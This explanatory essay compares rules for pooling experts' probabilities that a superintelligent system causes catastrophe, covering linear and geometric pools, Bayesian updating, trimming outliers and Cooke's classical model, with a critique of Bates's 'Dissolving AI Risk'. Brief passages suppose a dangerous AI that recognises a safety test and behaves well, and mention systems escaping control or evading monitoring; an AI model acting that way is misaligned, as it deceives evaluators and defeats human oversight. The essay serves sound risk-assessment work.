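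The guarantee covers only choices between two options. In the comments on his post, Pettigrew accepts that the best option under a linear pool can be one that no expert ranks first. For example, one expert might want to release a system to everybody and another might want to refuse any release, while a restricted release is best under the averaged probability. Both experts would have ranked the restricted release second, so it is a compromise that a committee might well have reached on its own.

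### Two conditions that only averages meet

Pooling rules are easier to assess by the conditions they satisfy than one formula at a time. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) describe two such conditions. The first is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. The second, unanimity, is that if the experts all hold the same opinions, the group should hold them too. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that only linear pools satisfy both conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes.

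The table above shows roughly why. Both experts put the total risk at 8%, so a rule that preserves their agreement must also give 8%. The rule combines their figures for extinction (2% and 6%) and for loss of control (6% and 2%) separately, and the two results must add up to that total. The results must also add up to the combined total for every other set of figures, and only weighted averages meet this requirement.

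The theorem requires an expert's weight to be the same for every event, which is inconvenient for a body that would like to use specialists. Suppose expert A is the authority on extinction and expert B on loss of control, and the body uses each one's probability for their own subject. It would record 2% for extinction and 2% for loss of control, or 4% in total, although both experts put the total at 8%.

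Unanimity seems hard to reject, although it has exceptions. The case for the other condition is mostly practical. Dietrich and List point out that it lets a panel deal with its questions one at a time and prevents anybody from manipulating the result by changing the list of questions. For example, a developer couldn't lower the pooled risk of extinction by persuading the certifying body to add a question about job losses. But they also argue that the condition can stop a group from making proper use of its members' information. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions but not as the best way to find the truth, which is presumably what a certifying body cares about more.

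The theorem doesn't apply when a certifying body asks only whether the system will cause a catastrophe. That question has two possible answers, and in such cases other rules, including averaging the log-odds, also satisfy both conditions.

### New evidence gives two different answers

The best-known objection to the linear pool arises when the experts receive new evidence. Suppose the system that the worked panel assessed now passes a safety test. All five experts agree that the chance of passing is 90% for a system that would not cause a catastrophe and 9% for one that would. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, the pass divides each expert's odds of catastrophe by ten.

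| | Before the test | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expert 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 0.10% |
| Expert 4 | 5% | 0.52% |
| Expert 5 | 60% | 13.04% |
| **Experts update, then the body averages** | | **2.7%** |
| **The body averages, then updates the average** | **13.3%** | **1.5%** |

The last two rows have the same experts and evidence, but at a threshold of 2% the body refuses the certificate if it averages last and issues it if it averages first. Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls the evidence could exploit this difference by choosing when to disclose it. A developer with a good test result would do better to withhold it until the body had averaged its experts' probabilities.

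Albert Madansky identified the problem in 1964. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, state his theorem that, for two experts who both have some weight, the two procedures give the same result only if the experts thought the evidence equally likely beforehand or agree about the risk once they have it. Experts who disagree enough to need a pooling rule will seldom meet either condition. Averaging the log-odds avoids the discrepancy when the experts agree on how strongly the evidence counts, as they do here.

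Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the discrepancy is a fault. They describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who wonder whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks she probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably didn't. When they learn that she won, it seems natural to trust Daniel somewhat more about today's race, because he made the better prediction. A rule that used fixed weights and gave the same answer whether the probabilities were averaged before or after updating on the news would prevent that.

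Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that a linear pool makes this adjustment automatically if the group averages before updating. The result is the same as if each expert had updated separately and the group had then multiplied each expert's weight by the probability that expert had given to the evidence, rescaling the weights to add up to 1. On the worked panel, the first four experts had given the system between an 86% and a 90% chance of passing, and the fifth had given it 41%. The fifth expert's weight therefore falls from 20% to about 10.5%, and the weighted average of the updated estimates is 1.5%.

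This reply succeeds if the body averages because it thinks one of its experts is right. A good prediction is evidence that the expert who made it is the right one, so 1.5% is the correct figure, and 2.7% comes from leaving the weights unchanged. Before the test, the body would need to ask every expert for the probability of a pass, since nobody can reconstruct that honestly afterwards.

This reply is weaker if the experts disagree about what the test can show, because a pass can reduce the influence only of pessimists who expected the system to fail. The fifth expert might believe that a dangerous superintelligence would recognise the test and behave well, and so would also pass 90% of the time. That expert would learn nothing from the pass and would stay at 60%. They would also keep their weight, because they predicted the result as well as anybody, and the pool would remain at about 12%.

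### Averaging can link separate risks

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose a catastrophe requires both the confinement and the emergency shutdown to fail. One expert gives each failure a 10% chance and another gives each a 50% chance, and both consider the failures independent. They put the risk of a double failure at 1% and 25%, which average to 13%. But if the certifying body first averages the chances of each failure, it gets 30% for both, and multiplying these gives only 9%.

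The 13% implies that the failures are linked, because once the confinement has failed, the pooled chance that the shutdown also fails rises from 30% to 43%. Neither expert believes they are linked. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a more serious fault than the dependence on order, and cite a proof by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that this fault exposes a group to bets it is certain to lose. But the averaged probabilities are consistent with each other, so the group is exposed to such bets only if it also bets on its members' shared belief that the failures are independent.

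It makes sense for the independence to disappear. If the body doesn't know which expert is right, a failed confinement is evidence that the pessimist is, so the body should then worry more about the shutdown. Dietrich and List also question whether a group should preserve every judgement of independence, since some are accidental and reflect no causal insight. They note that the main alternatives to linear pooling don't preserve independence either. In practice, it is better to average the experts' final answers, because averaging each step in a calculation like Carlsmith's and then multiplying the averages could give a noticeably lower risk from the same panel.

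### Good forecasters can have a bad average

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they predict. For example, about 20% of the events to which they give a 20% chance occur. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is miscalibrated, provided more than one of them has nonzero weight.

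An invented example shows how this happens. There are 400 machines, with 100 in each of four groups. One group has only worn bearings, one has only cracked casings, one has both defects and one has neither. The breakdown rate is 80% for machines with both defects, 40% for those with one and zero for those with neither. One inspector can see only the bearings and another only the casings. Both are perfectly calibrated, putting the chance of a breakdown at 60% when they see a defect and 20% when they don't.

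| Defects | Bearing inspector | Casing inspector | Average | Machines that break down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| One | 60% or 20% | 20% or 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The average is too moderate at both the high and low ends because each inspector has information the other lacks. When both say 60%, they have found two separate reasons to worry, and the right answer is higher than 60%. This is the exception to unanimity, since people who agree for different reasons may together have grounds for a more extreme opinion than any of them holds.

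Correcting an average for this is difficult when nobody knows what probabilities the experts started from. Mennen describes two experts who each collect independent evidence and arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence should lower the probability to 10% if both started at 50%, but raise it to 50% if both started at 10%. For machines, the starting point is the overall breakdown rate, but there is no such rate for superintelligent systems. An average of 13.3% might therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which from the five estimates alone.

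How much this matters for a real panel depends on what evidence its members have shared. Experts from different AI companies may each know about test results that their employers keep secret, which would make the panel resemble the two inspectors. The body could reduce the problem by making them share those results before they give their estimates. But if two experts have read the same evidence and still answer 0.1% and 60%, at most one of them can have interpreted it correctly. That is closer to the situation in which averaging is exactly right, although the body still has to decide how likely each expert is to have interpreted the evidence correctly.

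## What happens when the odds are averaged?

The main rival to the linear pool, called the geometric pool, combines the experts' odds instead of their probabilities. It raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The pooled probability is then P = O/(1 + O). The weights again add up to 1, so with five equal weights the body multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root to get O.

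Logarithms make this easier, because they turn the product into an ordinary weighted average of the log-odds. For the worked panel, the average is

(−6.91 − 5.29 − 4.60 − 2.94 + 0.41)/5 = −3.87,

which corresponds to odds of 0.021 and a probability of 2.05%. The linear pool gave 13.32% for the same five answers. Without the fifth expert the geometric pool is 0.71%, against 1.65% for the linear pool.

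With a threshold of 2%, the certifying body still narrowly refuses the certificate. It would have issued one if the fifth expert had said 56% instead of 60%. Under the geometric pool, five optimistic colleagues are enough to bring the panel's figure below 2% despite the fifth expert's estimate, compared with at least 166 under the linear pool.

### Why odds and not probabilities

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds can give different risks for the same opinions, depending on how the question is asked. For the worked panel, the geometric mean of the probabilities of catastrophe is 1.72%, so the body would issue the certificate. If the body had asked how likely the system was *not* to cause a catastrophe, the same experts would have answered 99.9%, 99.5%, 99%, 95% and 40%. The geometric mean of those answers is 82.1%, which leaves a risk of 17.9%, so the body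 would refuse.

The geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe should add up to 100%, but their total is 83.9%. Dividing each mean by that total corrects this, and the probability of catastrophe becomes 1.72/83.9, or 2.05%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds gives. Averaging the odds avoids the problem because the odds against an event are 1 divided by the odds for it, and geometric means preserve that relationship.

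### Updating before or after pooling

When the system in the earlier example passed its safety test, the linear pool came to 2.7% or 1.5%, depending on whether the experts updated before or after the body averaged. The geometric pool gives one answer. Let K be the probability of the evidence if the system would cause a catastrophe, divided by its probability if the system would not. All five experts put these at 9% and 90%, so K is 0.1, and Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by K. Pooling the updated odds gives

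(K × o₁)^w₁ × … × (K × oₙ)^wₙ = K^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × O = K × O,

because the weights add up to 1. The body would also reach K × O by pooling first and updating afterwards. On the worked panel, both routes lead to 0.21%.

Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because from the outside the panel behaves like one person who follows Bayes' rule. The property removes the developer's incentive to hold back a good test result until the body has done its averaging. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under certain technical conditions, only weighted geometric pools have it. For a single yes-or-no question, though, other rules have it too. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the experts in the same order, so a body that used the median answer, or the highest, would also get the same result whether it combined the odds before or after the test result came in.

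The derivation assumes that everyone agrees on K, but experts who disagree about AI often disagree about what a test can show. In the earlier variation, the fifth expert expected a dangerous system to pass the test as often as a safe one, and the linear pool stayed at about 12%. The geometric pool would fall from 2.05% to 0.33%, even though that expert considers the test worthless.

Another objection, which Elkin and Pettigrew illustrated with their racegoers, is that a good prediction should earn an expert more influence. If the body reweights the experts by how well each predicted the pass, as in Raiffa's result for the linear pool, the geometric pool comes to 0.12% instead of 0.21%. The order of pooling and updating then matters again. External Bayesianity is attractive only if the body learns about the system from the evidence and learns nothing about its experts.

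### How far one expert can move the result

The slope of a pooling rule is the change in the pooled probability for a small change in one expert's estimate. For the linear pool it is the expert's weight, wᵢ. For the geometric pool it is

dP/dpᵢ = wᵢ × P(1 − P) / (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The denominator is largest when the expert's estimate is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%. Experts with estimates near 0% or 100% therefore affect the result much more than those with estimates near 50%.

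| Expert's estimate | Slope, geometric pool | Slope, linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.085 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.017 | 0.2 |

If the fifth expert moves from 60% to 59%, the geometric pool falls by about 0.017 percentage points, a twelfth of the fall in the linear pool. Even if the fifth expert moved to 99%, the geometric pool would rise to only 4.6%, while the linear pool would rise to 21.1%.

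The first expert has the most influence. Lowering that expert's estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001% barely changes the linear pool but reduces the geometric pool from 2.05% to about 0.5%. The fifth expert would have to go from 60% to 99.93% to cancel this out. So a single very optimistic expert can get the system certified under the geometric pool, much as a single pessimist can block certification under the linear pool. Experts who have worked on AI safety for years may have good reasons to say 50% rather than 70%, but it is hard to imagine what evidence about an untested superintelligence could distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

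An estimate of exactly 0% is even worse, because its odds are zero. This makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled probability is 0% whatever the other four experts think. Similarly, an estimate of 100% makes the pooled probability 100%. If a panel includes both estimates, the geometric pool is undefined.

The usual fix for an answer of 0% is to replace it with a small positive number, on the assumption that nobody is completely certain. But the result depends heavily on which number the body chooses. If the first expert on the worked panel says 0% and the body records 0.01%, the pooled probability is 1.3%. If the body records 1%, the pooled probability is 3.2%, which is higher than if the expert had said 0.1%. A body that intends to average the odds would do better to forbid answers of 0% and 100%.

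### When experts fear different catastrophes

The geometric pool has a weakness that appears only when the body distinguishes between kinds of catastrophe. In the earlier example, expert A gave 2% to extinction and 6% to a survivable loss of control, while expert B gave 6% and 2%, so both put the total risk at 8%. The body takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each of the three outcomes (the two catastrophes and no catastrophe), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The pooled total risk is 7.0%.

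The gap grows when the experts disagree more sharply about what will go wrong. Suppose A gives 7.99% to extinction and 0.01% to loss of control, and B gives the reverse. Each still puts the total at 8%, but the pooled total is 0.6%, because each expert nearly rules out the other's scenario. If the body had asked only about catastrophe in general, the pooled figure would have been 8%.

Dietrich and List observe that rules designed to make proper use of the experts' information typically lose an advantage of the linear pool, which gives an event the same probability even if the list of other questions changes. Without that protection, a developer could lower the measured risk by persuading the certifying body to divide catastrophe into more categories. A body that pools geometrically should therefore settle on a single question about catastrophe and pool the answers to that.

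### The case for the geometric pool

Many forecasters nevertheless recommend the geometric pool as the default, because they value external Bayesianity and because it has usually beaten the plain average in forecasting contests. They also argue that it is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Suppose one expert says 10% and a better-informed colleague says either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases, so most of what the colleague knows is lost. The geometric pool is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

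This example is less persuasive than it looks because we already know that the second expert is better informed. A certifying body that knew this should give that expert more weight whichever rule it used. With a panel on superintelligence, the body usually doesn't know whether the extreme answer comes from the best-informed member or the most careless one.

A different argument starts from how to penalise a bad forecast. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who said 0.1% before a catastrophe would lose 6.9 points, and someone who said 0.0001% would lose 13.8. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Reporting 25%, their geometric pool, gives a penalty 0.11 points lower than the average penalty from picking one expert at random, whether or not the event happens. No other number guarantees as large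 an improvement. If the penalty is instead the square of the error, the number with the best guarantee is 30%, their linear pool.

So the choice between the rules depends partly on which mistakes matter. The logarithmic score suits someone who would strongly regret saying one in a million when the right figure was one in a thousand. It is less clear whether a certifying body should care about this mistake, since it would issue the certificate at either figure and a catastrophe would cause the same loss.

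Supporters of the geometric pool generally recommend averaging the probabilities instead when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, like accounts A and B in the earlier example. They reserve the geometric pool for people who have already weighed all the arguments. But two experts may both claim to have done this when each is reporting the result of a single model.

### When each expert has separate evidence

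If every expert gives the same probability, the geometric pool returns that probability. It would therefore give the same wrong answer as the linear pool when the two machine inspectors agree.

Multiplicative pooling accounts for experts having separate evidence by multiplying their odds without taking a root. Suppose two experts both started with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and each then found independent evidence that favours safety by 9 to 1. Each now reports a 10% risk. Their combined evidence favours safety by 81 to 1, so the pooled risk is about 1.2%. Dietrich and List argue that the choice between geometric and multiplicative pooling depends on whether the experts' opinions rest on shared or private information.

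Razo and Cohen (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, a study of the product rule that began with quantum measurement. They consider two inputs raised to the same exponent. If the inputs are equally weighted opinions, the exponent should be 1/2, which gives the geometric pool and preserves both unanimity and external Bayesianity. If they are separate factors, such as two independent pieces of evidence, the exponent should be 1, so that a neutral input, with odds of 1, leaves the other unchanged. Under the geometric pool, however, an expert who answers 50% because they have no idea pulls the combined probability towards 50%.

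Razo and Cohen add that every positive exponent ranks the possible outcomes in the same order. The choice of exponent therefore doesn't affect whether catastrophe is judged more likely than not, but it can affect whether the combined probability falls below a threshold such as 2%.

They also warn that multiplying two people's final opinions generally counts their shared starting point twice. To correct for this, the body needs to know the odds from which the experts began, o₀, and use

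O = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀).

On the worked panel, almost everything depends on that starting point.

| Probability from which all five experts started | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 250 million |
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 28% |

An answer of 1% reflects strong evidence of safety if the expert started at 50%, but no evidence at all if the expert started at 1%. With a starting point of 1%, the fifth expert's 60% reflects strong evidence of danger. Nobody knows the right starting point for superintelligence. The assumption of separate evidence is also badly wrong, because the experts have surely read many of the same papers. It would be reckless to certify a system based on the 1 in 250 million figure.

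Extremizing is a milder correction for the same problem. The body multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Each expert is assumed to have only part of the evidence and to hedge accordingly, so the group should be more confident than its members. With a factor of 1.5, the worked panel's log-odds go from −3.87 to −5.80 and the risk falls from 2.05% to 0.30%, so the body would now issue the certificate. A factor of 5 would reproduce the 1 in 250 million, because it cancels the fifth root.

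For a rare catastrophe, then, extremizing nearly always favours the developer, because it treats 50% as the neutral point and pushes lower probabilities further down. If the experts had started from 0.1% and hedged towards it, the correction should move the pool away from 0.1%, and a factor of 1.5 would raise 2.05% to 8.7%. A certifying body would need a reason to choose one neutral point over the other, as well as evidence that its experts hedge too much.

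### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The best-known use of the geometric pool on AI catastrophe, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, produced a strikingly low figure. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), if built, would escape control and cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, but noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

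Bates asked for the overall probability and for the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's. Each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. The pooled answers to the steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. The overall answers pooled to 23.2% for everyone and 39.1% for the self-described experts. Most of that difference came from the fifth step, whether an AI with access to powerful resources would go on to disempower humanity, where the experts averaged 75.9%.

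None of this suggests a low risk. The low figure, about 1.6%, came from a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. For each of six steps, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and took the geometric pool of the products. More than half of the products were below 3%.

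The products tend to be low because a high answer can't offset a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%. Bates argues that people overlook this when they think about a chain of uncertain steps, and so overestimate the risk at the end.

### Should possible worlds be averaged geometrically?

Critics of the essay objected to its last step. Bates described the 5,000 products as possible worlds, some safer than others. If they are, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the products, about 9.6%. The same reasoning gave an overall risk of 15.75% for accounts A and B, whereas a geometric pool with the same weights would give 3.4%.

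Bates's own results also rule out 1.6% as the overall risk. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, even if every other world is safe.

In reply, Bates defended the geometric pool only weakly and said that the spread of risks mattered more than any average. Suppose one electrician wired half the houses in a town so badly that they are likely to catch fire, and the rest are sound. A homeowner who prepares for the average risk does the wrong thing in either kind of house. It is better to find out who did the wiring. This is good advice for a certifying body that can run more tests before it decides. If it can't find out which kind of world it is in, the risk it faces is still the arithmetic mean.

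Another problem is that the simulation mixes answers from people with very different views. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's probability from one person or the other at random, the products average only 2.6%. Most of these products represent imaginary people who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. Bates found some correlation between respondents' answers to different steps, though not enough to overturn the general result. He also recalculated the figures without mixing respondents.

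| How the survey answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from randomly mixed respondents, multiplied | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own steps, multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Each respondent's direct answer | – | 23.2% |

Replacing the geometric pool with the arithmetic mean raises the first figure sixfold, while keeping each person's answers together less than doubles it. The last two geometric pools also differ tenfold, although they come from the same survey. Bates would attribute this gap to poor intuition about chains of probabilities. Respondents could equally have forgotten to assume the earlier steps when they judged the later ones, or known of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. Either would make the multiplied figures too low, and the geometric pool then gives the lowest of those figures even more weight.

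One critic suggested using both kinds of average in turn. The body would pool the experts' opinions about each step geometrically, estimate its remaining uncertainty about the steps, and take the arithmetic mean over that uncertainty. This method treats combining opinions and combining possible worlds as different tasks, but the body must decide which of the two a disagreement represents. If the fifth expert on the worked panel weighed the same evidence as the others and judged it differently, that expert's 60% is one opinion among five. If the expert instead believes in an account of how superintelligence behaves that the other four have never seriously considered, the 60% applies to a possible world, and the body should ask how likely that world is.

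## Should an outlier be trimmed, given less weight or kept?

Both kinds of average include every expert's answer. A certifying body could instead limit the influence of extreme answers by dropping them, changing them or giving them less weight. For the worked panel, this mostly means deciding what to do about the 60% answer.

### Trimming, Winsorizing and the median

A trimmed mean drops a set share of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. A Winsorized mean keeps everyone on the panel but replaces each extreme estimate with the nearest one that trimming would have kept. The median is the middle estimate, which is what remains after trimming as much as possible. The table applies these rules to the worked panel, with one estimate at each end treated as extreme.

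| Rule | Estimates used | Result | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 60% | 13.32% | Refuse |
| Winsorized mean | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5% | 2.40% | Refuse |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5%, 1%, 5% | 2.17% | Refuse |
| Trimmed mean of the log-odds | 0.5%, 1%, 5% | 1.37% | Issue |
| Median | 1% | 1% | Issue |

Once the body trims or Winsorizes the estimates, the fifth expert could give any answer from 5% to 100% without changing the result. The fourth expert's 5% then matters most, contributing 1.67 of the trimmed mean's 2.17 percentage points. If that estimate fell below 4.5%, the body would issue the certificate.

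Trimming one estimate from each end also stops working when there are two pessimists. If the fourth expert moved to 60% as well, the trimmed mean would jump to 20.5%, while the median would stay at 1%. The textbook chapter *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* lists this resistance to small groups as an advantage of the median. Another advantage is that the median is the same whether the analyst works with probabilities or their logarithms. Its disadvantage is that it makes little use of the other estimates. On a panel with an odd number of members, the median is below the threshold exactly when most members' estimates are, so a body that used it would in effect decide by majority vote.

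### Why trimming both ends favours approval

Dropping one estimate from each end is fair when estimates can stray about as far in either direction, as judges' scores usually can in a diving competition, but probabilities near zero have almost no room below them. Winsorizing, which replaces each extreme estimate with the next closest one, has the same problem. On the worked panel of five experts, it raises the lowest estimate by 0.4 percentage points, which adds 0.08 points to the average, and lowers the highest by 55 points, which subtracts 11.

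Dropping the top and bottom quarters of the answers would also lower the mean in the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, which was 18.3%. The median was 10% and the middle half of the answers lay between 1% and 25%, so half of the remaining answers would be between 1% and 10% and half between 10% and 25%. Their mean would be between 5.5% and 17.5%, whatever the individual answers were.

A supporter of trimming could reply that the ordinary average is biased the other way, since one pessimist can block a certificate but no single optimist can secure one. That is a reason for some protection against a careless pessimist, but trimming removes a correct pessimist's estimate just as readily.

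*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) confirms with simulations that averaging is exactly right when one of several rival accounts applies. In that case, dropping the fifth expert means giving their account no chance of being right, although a 0.6% chance would be enough to raise the pooled risk to 2%. A body that certifies the system on the average of the other four is acting as though it were more than 99% sure that the fifth is wrong.

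### When trimming improves a forecast

The best case for trimming comes from forecasts of quantities such as inflation, where each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, show that a linear pool of such forecasts tends to become underconfident as the forecasters disagree more.

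Suppose five economists expect inflation of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point. Their linear pool has a standard deviation of 1.73 points because it includes their disagreement as well as each economist's uncertainty. If the pool is too wide, the analyst can drop the economists at 1% and 5%, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.29 points. Jose and his colleagues call this exterior trimming.

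When forecasters are overconfident and hold similar views, the pool is too narrow, so they recommend the opposite, interior trimming, which drops the moderate forecasts. Dropping the economist at 3% raises the standard deviation in the example to 1.87. Using forecasts from American and European surveys of professional economists, they found that trimmed pools can beat the linear pool.

This is harder to apply to a yes-or-no question, because a single probability has no spread to adjust without moving its centre. Exterior trimming gives the worked panel 2.17%. Interior trimming gives 16.4% if the body drops only the middle estimate, and 30.05% if it drops the middle three. The panel's wide disagreement is a reason for exterior trimming. However, four of the five experts gave similar answers and might all be overconfident, which is a reason for interior trimming. Economists can check many past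 surveys to see which fault their pool has, but the certifying body has no earlier superintelligence to check against.

The same three researchers reached a related conclusion in *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, which considers forecasters who are overconfident and have also fitted their methods too closely to chance patterns in past data. The ranges implied by the mean forecast then contain the true value too often, and those implied by the median too seldom, so the researchers recommend a trimmed average. They tested this mainly on random forests, a machine-learning method that averages hundreds of simple models. Here too, researchers can use known outcomes to choose how much to trim.

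Satopää objects more generally, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, that trimmed means and medians are inefficient when forecasters have different information, because they always lie between the lowest and highest forecasts. A plain average has the same problem, as in the example of the two machine inspectors. Trimming can make it worse, because an expert with evidence nobody else has seen is likely to give one of the highest or lowest forecasts. If the fifth expert were the only one who knew about a failed safety test, trimming would remove the most useful information the panel had.

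### Giving less weight to distant opinions

A less drastic approach is to keep every estimate but reduce the weight of those far from the rest. In the method that Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, propose, a computer revises each expert's probability on the expert's behalf. The new probability is a weighted average of everyone's, and for a yes-or-no question the weight that expert i gives to expert j is proportional to

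1 / (ε + |pᵢ − pⱼ|),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Experts therefore listen most to those who nearly agree with them. The computer repeats the revision with new weights until all the probabilities are the same, which Carvalho and Larson prove will always happen.

In the paper's example, with ε set at 0.01, experts who give 90%, 5% and 20% converge on about 31.8%, while the average of their estimates is 38.3%. On the worked panel, the same method gives about 5.9%. It reduces the fifth expert's effective weight from 20% to roughly 7%, but the body would still refuse the certificate.

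The method assumes that experts prefer opinions close to their own. Carvalho and Larson justify this by supposing that each expert's reward depends on a score based on squared errors. An expert who believes the risk is 60% then expects a colleague who says 50% to score better than one who says 1%. An expert who believes it is 1% expects the reverse, and neither expectation is evidence about the system. The final figure moves towards the larger group, which helps only if its members reached their views independently. If all four optimists relied on the same reassuring paper, the method would give less weight to the one expert who rejected it.

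Whether an estimate counts as an outlier also depends on how the body measures distance. The fourth expert's 5% is only 4.9 percentage points from the most optimistic expert's 0.1% and 55 points from the pessimist's 60%, but in log-odds it is closer to the pessimist's estimate (a difference of 3.35) than to the optimist's (3.96).

The choice of scale also affects which expert seems to be exaggerating. If sources exaggerate their log-odds by a known factor, Tammet and colleagues show that dividing the log-odds by that factor corrects them. If all five experts exaggerate twofold, the 60% becomes 55% and the 0.1% becomes 3.1%. On the log-odds scale, the lowest answer therefore needs the most correction.

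In 1986, Barlow and colleagues proposed a rule under which an expert's weight depends only on the distance to the most distant colleague. Carvalho and Larson criticise this rule because one stray opinion can reduce the weight of a whole majority that agrees and is right. If the body measured distance in percentage points, the rule would hardly change the worked panel's result, because every expert has a colleague at least 55 points away. The fifth expert would keep a weight of 19.6%, and the pooled probability would be 13.1%.

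### Cooke's classical model

All these rules evaluate experts by their answers to the question in dispute, whereas the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses their answers to other questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works.

The analyst first writes test questions about quantities in the experts' field. The experts don't know the true values when they answer, but the analyst knows them or soon will. For each quantity, an expert might give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 such questions.

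Each expert then receives a calibration score, which in simplified form is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose 90% ranges miss 2 of 10 true values scores about 0.26, because bad luck could easily explain that result, while one whose ranges miss 7 of the 10 scores about 0.000009.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the product, but gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

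| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 75% |
| B | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 25% |
| C | 0.000009 | 2.5 | 0.00002 | 0% |

Expert C is the most precise but gets no weight because their ranges were so often wrong. Differences in calibration this large are common. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

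Colson and Cooke tested the model by setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and checking the combined forecast on the rest. The model beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Its calibration was only about three-quarters as good as that of equal weights, but it scored higher because its forecasts were about twice as informative. A certifying body might not want to accept worse calibration for more informative forecasts, since a precise but wrong estimate could lead it to approve a dangerous system. Cooke was also assessing his own method. The check covers only test questions, because the outcomes the experts were hired to predict seldom become known.

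In the worked panel, the pooled probability depends on which experts pass the cut-off. It can't exceed 5% if the fifth expert falls below the cut-off, but it is 60% if only the fifth expert passes.

### Test questions for an unprecedented event

No superintelligent systems have existed yet, so the body can't test experts on how earlier ones behaved. It could instead ask them to predict how well AI systems will perform next year, how often professional attackers will get past a particular safeguard, or how often a current system will try to evade monitoring during a test. The last two questions are closer to what the body needs to know, but they concern systems that people can still test and control. The experts may disagree mainly about what happens when people no longer can.

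Carvalho and Larson warn that past success is not necessarily a good guide to future success. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that performance on questions with known answers may not be relevant to the one whose answer is unknown. A dozen test questions can also reveal that an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they are too few to show whether the expert can tell a risk of 0.1% from a risk of 1%.

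The most useful questions would be ones on which optimists and pessimists make different predictions because they disagree about the danger. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such questions for AI risk. Experts draw a branching diagram of earlier events that would change their forecast of the final outcome, and the researchers measure how informative each event would be.

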